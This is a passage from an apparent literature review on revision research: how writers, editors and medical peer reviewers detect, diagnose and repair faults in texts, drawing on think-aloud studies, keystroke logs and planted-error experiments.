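- The second concerned sentences. "Controlled" writers paused for longer between sentences and then produced longer stretches of text without stopping. "Spontaneous" writers paused briefly and revised more as they went.

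Two judges rated the articles on a nine-point scale, considering the coherence of the argument, originality and tone. Structural revision had no direct relationship with these ratings and mattered only in combination with outlining and sentence control. Among students without an outline who did a lot of structural revision, ratings rose by 1.65 points for each unit on the measure of sentence control, but there was no significant relationship among those without an outline who wrote straight through.

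Among students who had made an outline, neither measure was significantly related to quality. The direct relationship between structural revision and quality in this group was close to zero (a slope of 0.05, p = 0.89), although Baaijen and Galbraith state in their discussion that structural revision was associated with poorer texts. They also did not assign students to revise more or less, so even the clear result among students without an outline does not establish that revising the structure improved the articles.

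Some of the structural revision in the logs also seems to have little to do with fixing faults. Students who did more of it tended to report a larger gain in their understanding of the topic, although the correlation was modest (0.24). They may have gone back because they had thought of something new. The structural measure also includes time spent scrolling and rereading, so a student could score closer to the "revising" end of the scale partly by checking earlier passages without changing them.

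### Problems that writers solve before drafting

Even a keystroke log cannot record the problems that writers solve before they type, in the mental "pre-text" that Witte described. According to Guislain, Witte thought the nature of this pre-text probably depended on the quality, kind and extent of the writer's planning.

Suppose three managers write the clinic memo. The first works out the percentages before starting and never writes that the reminders are making patients more reliable. The second writes the claim, checks the figures and deletes it. The third writes it and leaves it in. A researcher who counts changes will record a global revision only for the second manager. The researcher would have to read the memos to learn that the first manager avoided the error and the third missed it.

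Planning of this kind could explain why the highly rated paper in Bridwell's study had few revisions, and why Faigley and Witte's experts changed less of their own work than the advanced students did. It cannot explain the larger changes the experts made to the students' essays, because the experts had not planned those essays.

Baaijen and Galbraith's results allow a partial check of whether planning removes structural problems in advance. If it does, students with an outline should have revised the structure less than students without one, but the type of plan had no significant relationship with either keystroke measure. The test is weak because five minutes is not long to plan an article, and the students without outlines had also listed their ideas and could have organised them mentally.

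Another of their results fits Witte's argument better. The researchers had used a questionnaire to select students who said they adapted their behaviour to the social situation either a lot or very little. Among students who wrote straight through, those who adapted more wrote articles that scored about 1.3 points higher on the nine-point scale. Among students who did a lot of structural revision, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Baaijen and Galbraith suggest that the students who adapted more were better at planning mentally, but they did not observe that planning directly.

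### Why a fault may survive a revision

Sommers asked her students why they had not made more changes. They essentially replied, she writes, that they "knew something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. So they had detected a global problem without being able to diagnose it. Someone reading only their drafts might have concluded that they had noticed only problems with the wording.

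An unchanged fault can therefore mean at least three things. A student who leaves the false conclusion in the clinic memo may not have seen that the two months had different totals, and would need help with detection. Another may see the problem but ignore it, perhaps because the memo is the manager's responsibility, and may need only a reason to revise. A third may suspect that the argument is wrong but not know how to fix it, and would need help with diagnosis and repair. Bridwell noted that her students varied substantially in whether they saw a need to revise or were willing to do so, and a count of changes cannot distinguish students who saw no need from those who were unwilling.

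The students' answers to Sommers are not conclusive either. The reply she prints combines what many students told her, and her question implied that there was more to change. Some of them may have sensed a larger problem only when she asked. Near the end of the article, she writes that students "do not see the incongruities" between what they intended and what they wrote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they sensed a larger problem. Perhaps they noticed some global problems and missed others.

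A change between drafts is also unreliable evidence that the writer detected a fault. Sommers's experienced writers revised partly to find out what they wanted to say. One of them might add a paragraph after having a new idea, without having found anything wrong with the old version. Researchers who treat every large change as the repair of a global problem will probably overestimate how many such problems experienced writers detect.

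### What students had learned about revision

Sommers argued that students made narrow changes because their teachers had taught them to revise that way. They applied rules from class and textbooks, and wrote for a teacher who would mark violations in the margin. If she is right, their drafts are better evidence of how they defined the task than of which problems they could find.

The 1979 survey in Wall and Petrosky's *Freshman Writers and Revision*, which Guislain cites, provides some support for this. Most of the students, who were in composition classes at the University of Pittsburgh, had seldom or never had to do more than correct errors, and only about half had often or sometimes had to do even that. About 60 per cent said that their high school classes had seldom or never discussed revision, and most had teachers who did not offer a better grade for revising further.

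Motivation may have mattered too. Sharon Pianko (1979) observed seventeen remedial and traditional student writers, none of whom attempted a major revision. She attributed this to their lack of commitment to school writing, which they wanted to finish quickly.

Other answers in Wall and Petrosky's survey suggest that teaching is only part of the explanation. The better writers did not report spending appreciably more class time on revision than the basic writers, but they had done more kinds of writing assignments and wrote more on their own outside school. A group of older students in the advanced course did report the most class discussion of revision, but it had only eleven members.

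Nearly three-quarters of the students could also describe something they had learned from a teacher who gave them a new understanding of revision, and about 90 per cent of those answers mentioned more than editing for errors. Students in the course for average writers valued revision for reorganising main points and bringing out central ideas far more than any other group. But the changes they reported making seemed limited to single sentences or smaller units. These students apparently had a fairly broad idea of what revision was for but did not know how to do it, much like the students who told Sommers that something larger was wrong.

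Wall and Petrosky caution that a survey records only what writers think they do. A survey also cannot distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of instruction. That requires experiments that change the instructions or the teaching.

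## Think-aloud studies of experts and novices at the same task

A student who leaves a false claim in an essay may have missed it or may have noticed it and moved on, and the draft doesn't show which. Researchers can sometimes tell the difference by asking people to voice their thoughts as they revise. Someone who reads a sentence and says "that can't be right" has detected a problem, even if they leave it unchanged. Giving experts and novices the same text removes the advantage experts have when they start from a better draft of their own.

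In the study that accompanied their 1986 model of revision, Flower, Hayes and colleagues had writers think aloud while revising the same text. They found that experts removed many more problems than they noticed.

### The coach's letter

In the task Becker describes, the researchers gave students, teachers and professional writers a letter from a college coach to a colleague about taking part in college sport, and asked them to turn it into a handout for first-year students. The letter contained planted errors, so the researchers could count how many the revisers detected and how many remained in the finished handouts.

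A coach writing to a colleague can assume knowledge that a new student lacks, and may dwell on matters that concern only coaches. Revising the letter for new students would therefore mean changing many sentences even if it had no errors. A reviser who only proofreads will produce a tidier letter that is still written for a coach. The letter's most serious fault is that it doesn't suit its new readers, and nobody can find that by checking one sentence at a time.

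The expert writers detected 58 per cent of the planted problems, but 91 per cent were gone by the time they finished. The students had more difficulty detecting the problems and added many new ones as they tried to rewrite the letter. Becker gives no percentage for the students, so it is unclear how far ahead the experts were. Becker also gives no separate figures for local and global problems, which would show whether the experts missed mainly slips of wording or larger faults.

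The students were presumably closer in age and situation to the handout's readers than anyone else in the study, but this did not make them good at judging what those readers needed.

### How many problems disappeared undetected

If the letter had contained exactly 100 planted problems, the experts would have detected 58 and removed 91, leaving 9 at the end. Even if they removed every problem they detected, they must have removed the other 33 without detecting them.

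This is the minimum, because the experts may have left some detected problems alone, which is one of the strategies in the model. In that case, more of the undetected problems must have disappeared to bring the total to 91. The maximum is 42, because the experts missed only 42.

| Out of 100 planted problems | If the experts removed everything they detected | If everything they missed disappeared |
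|---|---|---|
| Detected and removed | 58 | 49 |
| Detected but left in | 0 | 9 |
| Undetected but gone | 33 | 42 |
| Undetected and left in | 9 | 0 |

Between 36 and 46 per cent of the problems that disappeared had therefore gone undetected. At least 79 per cent of the problems the experts missed (33 of 42) were absent from their handouts anyway. Someone who judged the experts by their handouts alone would have greatly overestimated how much they had noticed.

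The 91 per cent does not measure quality either, because deleting the whole letter would remove every planted problem. A good handout must also tell students what they need to know and contain no new faults, which is where the students' rewriting went wrong.

### Two reasons to stop looking

Flower and colleagues used two rules to explain the gap between detecting problems and removing them. Experts who found a global problem stopped searching for others (the precedence rule), and experts who encountered a great many faults found it quicker to rewrite (the density rule).

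These rules should produce different transcripts. If experts follow the precedence rule, they should report few problems after mentioning a global one, and most of the errors they miss should be in the part of the letter they had not yet read closely. If they follow the density rule, they should keep reporting errors until they decide to rewrite, and they should decide sooner when the letter has more errors. Researchers could separate the rules by using one version of the letter with a single global fault and another with many local ones. The original task gave experts both reasons to rewrite, because the letter had to be revised for a new audience and also contained planted errors.

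Both rules depend on the reviser being free to rewrite. The experts had to produce a new document, so much of the coach's wording would have disappeared anyway. An editor who must change a colleague's report as little as possible will keep most of its wording. If that editor misses 42 per cent of the errors, most of the missed errors will probably still be in the report when it goes out.

Becker concludes from the study that diagnostic skill is often the most important factor in successful revision. The experts removed at least a third of the planted problems without detecting them, let alone diagnosing them, which seems to contradict this. But diagnosing and fixing one global problem may also remove many local ones. An expert who recognises that the letter is written for a fellow coach, and rewrites it for students, may remove a dozen smaller faults. If so, Becker is right that diagnosis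 is important, but success depends on diagnosing the largest problem rather than on how many problems the reviser diagnoses.

Rewriting alone cannot explain the experts' success, because the students rewrote too. Becker attributes the students' new problems to weak detection, especially when they were trying to decide which intentions to concentrate on. Weak detection would explain why they left faults in their new sentences, but not why they wrote faulty sentences in the first place. The experts may have been better at composing a handout.

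### Skilled writers who start again

Some readers got the impression from the 1986 study that rewriting is less efficient than repairing a text, because the reviser has to generate new text when a well-chosen repair might be enough. A doctoral researcher challenged this view in 1987 after studying four skilled college writers, whom he chose because they had tried to publish in college publications.

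Three of the four writers seemed to start their papers again from scratch. When the researcher compared their drafts, he found that the new versions developed material from the old ones. Faigley and Witte's categories did not measure these elaborations adequately. He concluded that skilled writers can make complex revisions that only look like fresh starts, and that this contradicts the idea that people who rewrite are less efficient.

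His evidence undermines the assumption that a writer who rewrites has given up on the earlier draft. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, which researchers could settle only by comparing the time or effort that rewriting and repair take to produce texts of similar quality. The four students were also revising their own work and knew which ideas they wanted to keep. Someone rewriting a coach's letter has to infer those ideas from the text, and may discard something the coach thought essential.

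The results from the experts with the coach's letter and from these four students suggest that rewriting suits people who know what the new version has to do. Revisers who don't know this may produce a different text with different faults.

### How experts and students define the task

In 1987 Hayes and colleagues contrasted novices, who defined the task narrowly, with experts, who saw revision as "a whole-text task". Guislain reports that the experts also knew more about planning the work, knew of more possible problems to look for, and divided their attention better among the parts of the job.

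An expert turning the coach's letter into a handout for first-year students might read it through once, list what those students would want to know, draft the handout and only then check the sentences. A student with no such plan is likely to start at the first sentence and correct whatever looks wrong. Sondra Perl similarly reported in 1979 that unskilled college writers saw revision as "an exercise in error-hunting".

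According to Hayes and colleagues, novices also based their goals on rules, whereas experts took the situation and the text's purpose into account. A rule that suits one situation can do harm in another. For example, a student who has learned never to address the reader as "you" in an essay may remove the word from a handout, where the reader needs it.

Hayes and colleagues observed that novices give themselves "far fewer problems to deal with from the start". This may explain why a student can finish quickly and feel satisfied. A student who set out to correct six sentences is done once those six are corrected. Telling that student to check more carefully may only lead them to recheck the same sentences.

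Some novices think about their readers but misjudge what those readers need. Guislain describes two case studies by Thomas Newkirk (1981). In one, a student left out important detail for fear of boring the audience. In the other, a student resisted a revision that the text needed, believing that there was only one way to express an idea. Both had a faulty idea of what a good text requires, and a reminder to consider the audience would not have helped either of them much.

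Carol Berkenkotter's study of Donald Murray, which Guislain cites, fits Hayes and colleagues' view that experts gain most from evaluating and revising their plans. Berkenkotter found that Murray, a prominent advocate of revision who insisted that "writing is rewriting", spent more time planning and editing than revising. She described his planning and revising as "virtually inseparable".

This makes diagnoses hard to count in a transcript. Suppose an expert reads the coach's letter and remarks, "I'd open with what students have to do to join a team." This is a plan for the handout, but it also implies a diagnosis, that the letter opens with the wrong thing for its new readers. A researcher who counts only explicit statements about faults would miss it, and would probably miss more such diagnoses in experts than in students, since experts plan more.

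### Professionals revising their own drafts

The coach's letter was an exercise, but professionals normally revise texts that matter to them. Horning's *Professional Writers and Revision* summarises nine case studies of people revising their own documents: two academics, three members of the clergy, two attorneys, an editor and a public relations specialist. None had "writer" as a job title, but all had to write extensively for their work. Each answered questions about how they wrote and what they wanted from the revision, then thought aloud while revising a draft. Horning wrote an account of each session and had the participant read it.

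Some of the writers' remarks illustrate detection and diagnosis. One person said "here's a sentence that needs help", detecting a problem but saying little about what it was. Another objected to "too many puhs" in a run of words beginning with "p", identifying the fault precisely enough to make the repair obvious. Experts do not always reach a diagnosis, and a professional may voice vague unease about one sentence and a precise objection to the next. Doubt about a single word sometimes stopped the work, as when one writer broke off to consult a thesaurus.

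The professionals also dealt with global problems. One changed an email into a letter and then into a formal memo as she reconsidered what kind of document she needed. An Episcopal priest had paired an Old Testament passage with one from the New Testament, and noted while revising that her sermon would have to explain the connection fully. Each of her sentences may have been clear, but without that explanation the congregation would not see how the two passages were related.

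Horning attributes the professionals' success partly to their knowledge of their own habits, including which strategies they tend to use and what to do when these fail. One writer, a strong introvert who would not normally ask for help, sought advice when she had trouble with a document. Horning contrasts this with novices, who may have no strategy beyond starting to write. But all nine of her subjects were professionals, so the evidence for this contrast comes from outside these case studies.

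She then followed a university writing teacher, whom she calls Subject A, through an hour's work on a page-and-a-half draft about what counts as revision. Subject A read the whole text first. She marked a paragraph that was out of place and moved it to the end to deal with later. She then concentrated on a paragraph about whether students are really revising if they only make the corrections their teacher has marked.

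In the margin she had written a note about teachers' comments disrupting "audience and purpose". She split the paragraph in two and added several sentences before the question, explaining that students get suggestions from classmates as well as teachers, and that a teacher's carry more force because the teacher gives the grade. This gives a reason why students might simply comply, which readers of the original paragraph had to work out for themselves.

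Subject A had done some of the diagnosis before the session. She told Horning that she tends to think in either-or terms and then reworks her drafts to reflect "more mature thinking", and she already felt that this draft had too many such contrasts. A writer who knows her usual faults can look for them directly, so the transcript may contain little reasoning about what kind of problem she has found.

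She also left a global problem unsolved. She believed a readable text needs an opening paragraph that states its point and the order of its ideas, but she had no specific thesis yet and was not sure she could write that paragraph. Someone who saw only this session's draft might think she had overlooked the missing thesis.

Two features of the session may have encouraged Subject A to think about larger problems. Just before she began, she answered questions that led her to discuss her thesis, readers and goals, which could have broadened her task definition. Horning, who was watching, was also the editor of the book the chapter was for, and she acknowledges that she was a participant as well as an observer.

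Professionals also get help that the revisers of the coach's letter apparently lacked. Horning writes that they usually ask subject experts to comment on the substance of a draft. One medical writer in her research constantly reworked his texts in response to doctors and university researchers. The reader of Horning's own book manuscript commented in detail on almost every page and added four pages on its organisation and argument. If a professional's final draft has a sound argument, another reader may have found the flaws in an earlier draft.

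### Editors at work

For *Professional Editing Strategies Used by Six Editors*, Bisaillon (2007) filmed six professional editors, whom she calls revision experts "par excellence", doing their normal work. She found that they detected errors by anticipating them and by comparing the text with what they knew. Their knowledge of a given point could be certain, uncertain or absent.

Editors who anticipate an error can search for it as well as stumble over it while reading. An editor who expects writers to confuse two similar words can check each use of them, including those that read smoothly. But editors may be slower to find kinds of errors they haven't learned to expect. If most of their experience is with human writers, their expectations may also fit a language model's drafts less well.

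The three states of knowledge suggest when an editor will stop to think. In the clinic memo, an editor is certain that "recieve" is misspelled and can correct it almost without pausing. The same editor may be uncertain whether "text-message" needs a hyphen, and look it up. The editor is ignorant of whether Dr Shah or Mrs Cole approves the wording, and has to ask the manager.

An editor who knows they are missing information can at least ask for it. But if the manager had written that the reminders began in April when they really began in March, nothing in the sentence would prompt the editor to ask.

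Editors cannot always correct local faults automatically. Roussel and Boivin, in *The Revision of Syntactic Errors Related to Complex Sentences in French L1*, note that correcting syntactic errors places a heavy load on the writer. A reviser may have to hold several clauses in mind to see that a sentence does not fit together. Editors may therefore stop to diagnose a faulty sentence but see at once that a memo needs a heading. How automatically a person can work probably depends on how familiar the problem is, as well as on its level.

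### What revisers leave unsaid

The proportion of problems an expert detects automatically is hard to estimate from transcripts, because they are probably least complete when people work fastest. Film can help a little, because it may show an editor correcting a word without comment.

Silent detection could also explain part of the gap in the 1986 results. If the experts had noticed another 10 of every 100 planted problems without saying so, their true detection rate would have been 68 per cent, and the minimum that disappeared undetected would have fallen from 33 to 23. Silent detection would explain the whole gap only if the experts had not mentioned more than a third of the problems they noticed (33 out of 91). That seems a lot, but it could be possible for people who fix familiar faults very quickly.

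Think-aloud studies probably miss more of what experts do than of what students do, because experts do more automatically, without saying it aloud. If so, the studies underestimate the experts' lead in detecting problems, and they may also underestimate their lead in diagnosing them. Teachers may be an exception, because they often tell students what is wrong with their essays and so may put into words what a professional writer would leave unsaid.

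Thinking aloud may also change how people revise. Sachs (2003), in *Reformulation, Noticing, and Second Language Writing*, examined the method's veridicality (how closely people's words match what they were thinking) and reactivity (how much having to speak alters the thinking). A student who must comment on every paragraph may read more carefully than usual and find more problems. Another may have too little attention left, while talking, to follow the argument.

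Researchers then have to decide which remarks count as detections and which as diagnoses. Hayes and Flower admitted, in an article about their early research on writing, that their decisions about what to study and how embodied "our scientific biases". A researcher who believes that experts recognise familiar patterns may count an expert's "ah, yes" as a diagnosis, while another would count it only as a detection.

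These studies are also small, because recording and analysing each session takes a long time. Horning summarises nine cases and Bisaillon filmed six editors. Cases like these can show that editors anticipate errors, but with six people, one unusual editor changes any percentage by about 17 points. Small studies are still a reasonable way to find ideas for larger ones to test. For instance, other researchers had found that two language learners' writing improved more when the quality of their noticing was better, and Sachs set out to confirm this with quantitative evidence.

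The 1986 figures come from a single text and an unusual task. Changing the readers of a letter makes a global problem hard to avoid, and it gave the experts good reason to start again. Adults who rearranged the short dolphin texts in Roussey and colleagues' experiment seldom dealt with the global errors first. Roussel and Boivin reduced the dependence on a single text by asking 16 advanced secondary school writers, aged 15 to 17, to think aloud while revising both a text of their own and one they were given. Their study separates detection, diagnosis and correction, but it covers only syntax errors and includes no weaker writers for comparison.

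Finally, the teachers' occupation may have given them an advantage, because teachers of first-year students know from experience what such students misunderstand. If the teachers produced a better handout than the students did, they may have relied more on this knowledge of the audience than on any general skill in revising. They might have no such advantage in turning the same letter into a notice for coaches.

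## Experiments with errors planted in texts

In these experiments, researchers take a sound text, insert faults of known kinds and ask readers to mark or list whatever is wrong. This eases two problems with think-aloud studies, in which researchers have to guess what revisers noticed but didn't mention, and rarely have time to record more than a few people. Readers don't have to talk while reading, and their marks are quick to score, so hundreds of people can take part.

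A researcher who plants errors in a text also knows how many there are to find. If an editor marks six problems in a colleague's report, nobody can say whether that is most of them or a tenth. With planted errors, the researcher can calculate the share found, separately for spelling, grammar and meaning.

That share can mislead on its own, because someone who underlines every sentence of the clinic memo will flag all its faults. A fuller score has two parts, which medical researchers call sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of faulty passages that a reader flags, and specificity is the share of sound passages that the reader leaves alone. The reader who underlines everything has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero.

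### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A reader may miss an error because they lack the knowledge to see it or because they fail to use knowledge they have. Hacker and colleagues (1994), in *Text Revision*, designed two experiments that help distinguish these causes. In one session, participants tried to detect spelling, grammatical and meaning errors in a text. In another, they tried to correct the same errors in workbook-style exercises. Such exercises show people where to look, so they test whether people can correct an error without having to find it.

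Each error then falls into one of four groups for each person:

| | Corrected in the exercise | Not corrected in the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected in the text** | The reader knew enough and used it. | The reader noticed something wrong but couldn't repair it. |
| **Missed in the text** | The reader knew enough but didn't use it. | The reader probably lacked the knowledge. |

Suppose a student reads the clinic memo and passes over the claim that the reminders are working. In a later exercise, the student has to compare 40 missed appointments out of 400 with 30 out of 300, and immediately answers that the rate is the same. The student could do the arithmetic but didn't realize that the memo's claim needed it. Another student answers that May was better because 30 is less than 40. That student would have missed the error however carefully they read the memo.

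Plumb and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Correction in Text*, called these two explanations the knowledge-deficit and processing-deficit hypotheses. Earlier studies had found that writers and editors of all ages and abilities have trouble correcting errors, and Plumb and colleagues asked which explanation accounts for most of the trouble. The answer matters for teaching, since more lessons on percentages would do little to help a student who can already do the sum.

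Using two sessions separates the explanations well for spelling and grammar, where an exercise can reproduce the error almost unchanged. It works less well for global problems, such as a faulty argument, because the researcher has to find the relevant sentences and put them together in the exercise, which is much of what a reader of the whole text must do alone. A student who succeeds at the exercise may know how to judge the argument but still be unable to find its parts when they are two pages apart. Classifying that difficulty as unused knowledge would wrongly suggest that the student was careless.

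In Parr's tests, which used one acceptable and five spoiled texts, pupils could mark a text down before they were asked to identify its fault. Older pupils used a wider range of standards to judge writing. Pupils whose judgements showed that they recognised a standard could usually, but not always, apply it explicitly. The exceptions are consistent with the idea that detection can come before diagnosis.

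Parr also measured five general mental skills in the same secondary school pupils:

- extracting the gist of a text
- taking another person's perspective
- organising material in working memory
- producing new ideas when old ones are already in view
- weighing alternatives in the abstract

All five measures correlated with how well pupils repaired the spoiled texts, and three still did when Parr analysed them together. Good revisers therefore probably differed from poor ones in more than their knowledge about writing, but these correlations cannot show that training in a skill such as extracting the gist would improve revising.

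### Doubts about the design

Planted errors have been common in research on reading as well as writing. Psychologists use them to study comprehension monitoring, which means keeping track of whether one understands a text. In *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, sixth-graders did poorly, as children had in earlier studies. The researchers were nevertheless uneasy about concluding that the children could not monitor their understanding, and they listed five major concerns about the method.

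A reader who does not report a planted error may still have understood the text. Children seldom meet a school text that contradicts itself, so a child who notices a contradiction may assume they misread it, or may invent an explanation that removes it. For example, a child told that whales never leave the water and later that a whale slept on the beach might decide that this whale was ill. The researcher will count the error as missed, although the child noticed the conflict and resolved it. Adults do this too, and thoughtful readers may do it more than careless ones.

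One way round the problem is to record how people read as well as what they report. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* examined how people's reading behaviour related to whether they later identified inconsistencies planted in texts. It concluded that readers actively checked whether the ideas in the text agreed with one another. But readers differed greatly in how they did this and in how many inconsistencies they found. An average detection rate can therefore describe a group in which some people find nearly all the inconsistencies and others almost none.

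Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Inserting a contradiction into finished prose may leave other signs, such as an abrupt change of subject, that readers notice before the contradiction itself. Writers who make an error unintentionally usually fit the surrounding sentences to it, so planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones of the same kind. On the other hand, a researcher can put more errors into a few pages than any competent writer would make, and readers who find several may stop looking.

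### When knowing the subject helps

Knowing the subject should help more with errors of meaning than with spelling errors, since "recieve" is wrong whatever the text is about. Deborah McCutchen, Mardean Francis and Shannon Kerr tested this in *Revising for Meaning* (1997) by asking students to revise texts on more and less familiar subjects. The students handled errors of meaning better when they knew the subject, so a student can seem to be a better reviser just because the text is on a familiar subject.

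But subject knowledge can also hide problems. John Hayes and colleagues demonstrated this knowledge effect in the 1980s by asking readers to mark whatever other people would find hard to follow in an unclear passage. Readers who had first seen a clear version marked fewer problems than those who had not. Because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves, they did not have to compare specialists with beginners, who would differ in many other ways.

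These two sets of results are compatible because they concern different faults. Knowledge helps readers spot statements that conflict with what they know, but it makes omissions harder to spot because readers fill them in without noticing. The receptionist who sent the clinic's reminders will see at once if the memo gives the wrong starting month, but may not notice that "she" is unclear.

Local knowledge might also make a reader less inclined to check an argument. A receptionist who has watched patients arrive on time all month may be too sure the reminders work to check the manager's claim about attendance.

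No single reader is well placed to find all of these faults, so asking "an expert" to check a document is not specific enough. Experts in the subject, in methods and in writing for the intended audience would each tend to miss different ones.

### One's own text and other people's

Writers know better than anyone what they meant, so the knowledge effect should be strongest when they reread their own work. Elsa Bartlett compared how well fifth-graders, aged about ten or eleven, found problems in their own texts and in texts by others. The problems were natural errors that teachers had detected, rather than planted ones. The pupils found about half of the problems in other people's texts but only about 10 per cent of those in their own.

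Children who can find half of the problems in another child's story have some idea of what a problem looks like, so a lack of knowledge about writing cannot easily explain a gap of that size. In their own stories, they apparently knew what was going on despite the missing words and unclear references. Pride may also have played a part, since a pupil loses nothing by pointing out a fault in someone else's work. The two sets of texts may also have contained different faults.

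Adults have similar trouble, and with smaller faults than Bartlett's figures might suggest. Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton found in *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (1993) that errors are harder to detect in one's own writing than in someone else's. This fits Becker's remark that writers tend to read the version in their heads.

These results affect how much we can learn from comparing successive drafts. Sommers's students revised their own essays, and people detect the fewest errors in their own writing. Their changes may have been narrow partly because inexperienced writers find it hard to see their own text as a stranger would. The experienced adults also revised their own essays, but years of dealing with editors may have taught them ways round this difficulty, such as putting a draft aside for a week. Stepping back from one's own text would then be a separate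 skill from recognising faults.

When everyone revises a text by somebody else, as with the coach's letter, authorship can't explain differences in their results, but the experiment also doesn't test how well people find problems in their own writing. The results are therefore better evidence of how people edit others' work than of how they revise their own. Reviewing a language model's draft is usually closer to editing, except when the reviewer supplied the notes behind the draft and so already knows its intended meaning.

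### Flawed manuscripts sent to medical reviewers

The experiments described so far mostly tested pupils and students on short texts. Medical journals have run much larger experiments on specialists reading finished professional prose. These experiments test peer review, in which researchers in the field report on a manuscript's weaknesses and recommend whether the journal should accept it. Several editors have planted flaws in a manuscript and counted how many the reviewers mentioned.

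William Baxt and colleagues, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. They received 203 reviews. On average, reviewers identified about a third of the major errors and just under a quarter of the minor ones. Sixty-eight per cent did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

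Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) planted eight weaknesses in a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Richard Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, adds in his editorial *Peer review* (1997) that nobody spotted more than five and 16 per cent spotted none.

In the largest of these experiments, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004, *Effects of training on quality of peer review*) took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and added nine major and five minor errors to each. They sent the reports to *BMJ* reviewers several months apart. Their later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), gives the average number of major errors reviewers found in each report.

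| Experiment | Planted flaws | Reviews | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | About 34% of major, 23% of minor |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, report 1 | 9 major, 5 minor | 418 to 522 for each report | 2.58 of 9 major (29%) |
| Report 2 | 9 major, 5 minor | | 2.71 of 9 major (30%) |
| Report 3 | 9 major, 5 minor | | 3.0 of 9 major (33%) |

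The numbers of reviews in the last three rows come from *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers. It also gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first report. The average was only 2.58, so the reviewers varied widely, much as the readers of inconsistent texts did.

The slight improvement from the first report to the third may not be real, because the reports were different and the weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first report found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

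The three teams used different texts, journals and errors, but in each study reviewers found on average between a quarter and a third of the errors. Reviewers who know they are in an experiment might make less effort, or more. Godlee and colleagues therefore sent the manuscript to one group in the journal's usual way, without telling them about the study. They found no significant differences between their groups, so awareness of the experiment probably did not account for the low scores.

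### Which flaws the reviewers found

A major flaw in a medical paper can be a local problem in the text. In all three of Schroter and colleagues' reports, reviewers detected biased randomisation more often than any other error, meaning that the researchers had not really left the choice of treatment to chance. For example, a report might state that patients who came in on Mondays received the new leaflet and everyone else received the old one. This has serious consequences for the study, but anybody who has learned to look for the fault can see it in that one sentence. A trained reviewer expects the methods section to include a sentence about randomisation and knows what it should contain.

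An unsupported conclusion, by contrast, is a fully global problem, because to find it a reviewer has to remember the results and compare them with what the authors claim several pages later. More than two-thirds of Baxt's reviewers missed it. Schroter and colleagues similarly warn editors not to expect reviewers to detect most major errors, especially those about the study's context. A reviewer can find those only by comparing the paper with something outside it, such as earlier research that makes the new study unnecessary.

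These specialists did best on a serious fault they could recognise on sight, and worse on faults that required them to relate one part of the paper to another or the paper to its field. In terms of Flower and colleagues' chess comparison, specialists seem to know more patterns of faulty procedure than of faulty inference.

Reviewers write reports for editors and have no duty to list every error, so they may have noticed errors they didn't report. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that some reviewers may have stopped once they had enough to condemn a paper, which would be the precedence rule from the 1986 model applied to peer review. If this were the main reason for the low scores, reviewers who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors than more lenient reviewers, but they reported more in both experiments that compared the two groups.

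Baxt's 117 reviewers who recommended rejection identified 39 per cent of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions identified 30 per cent, and the 15 who would have accepted the manuscript identified 17 per cent. Among Schroter's reviewers, over 60 per cent of those who rejected a report mentioned the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the rest. Some reviewers who rejected the papers may have stopped once they had found enough to justify rejection, and could perhaps have listed more errors. This cannot explain what the lenient reviewers missed, because they had not found enough to reject the paper.

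Many reviewers reached a sound verdict without seeing the largest fault. In Baxt's experiment, 59 per cent of those who made a recommendation chose rejection, but only 32 per cent of reviewers realised that the conclusions were unsupported. At least a quarter of the reviewers must therefore have rejected the paper on other grounds. This may be good enough for a journal editor, because rejection for any reason keeps the flawed paper out of the journal. But the reviews would be inadequate if the editor passed them to the authors, who then fixed every listed fault and sent the paper elsewhere with its conclusion intact.

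### How expectations and instructions change what reviewers find

Plumb and colleagues' question about writers also applies to these reviewers, who may have missed errors because they did not know enough about trials or because they did not apply what they knew.

EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues prepared two versions of a trial report. One version reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between the treatments, but they were otherwise identical. The researchers randomly assigned 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals to the versions. Reviewers detected more errors in the version with no difference. They also rated the same methods higher in the positive version and were more likely to recommend that version for publication.

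Because the reviewers were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally knowledgeable. If reviewers of the positive paper found fewer errors, some of them must have missed errors they knew enough to find. Apparently they had less reason to look for errors when they welcomed the result. Likewise, the clinic manager's colleagues might check the arithmetic at once if the memo said that the reminders had failed.

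Instructions may make a larger difference than expectations. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019) compared the usual peer review of trial reports with reviews by early-career researchers who had received training and used an online tool. The tool took them through the items in CONSORT, a guideline on what a trial report should contain. The reports were real manuscripts with natural shortcomings, and the researchers measured both sensitivity and specificity:

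| | Early-career researchers with the tool | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequately reported items that reviewers flagged (sensitivity) | 83.6% | 19.0% |
| Adequately reported items that reviewers left alone (specificity) | 62.9% | 79.9% |

In the usual process, reviewers flagged 19 per cent of the inadequate items and 20 per cent of the adequate ones, so their flags had practically nothing to do with whether an item was properly reported. The early-career researchers caught more than four times as many of the inadequate items but also raised more false alarms. When they checked how the trial had generated its random sequence, they caught more inadequate descriptions than the usual reviewers and raised fewer false alarms. When they checked outcomes, they caught nearly 95 per cent of the inadequate descriptions but also flagged more than half of the adequate ones.

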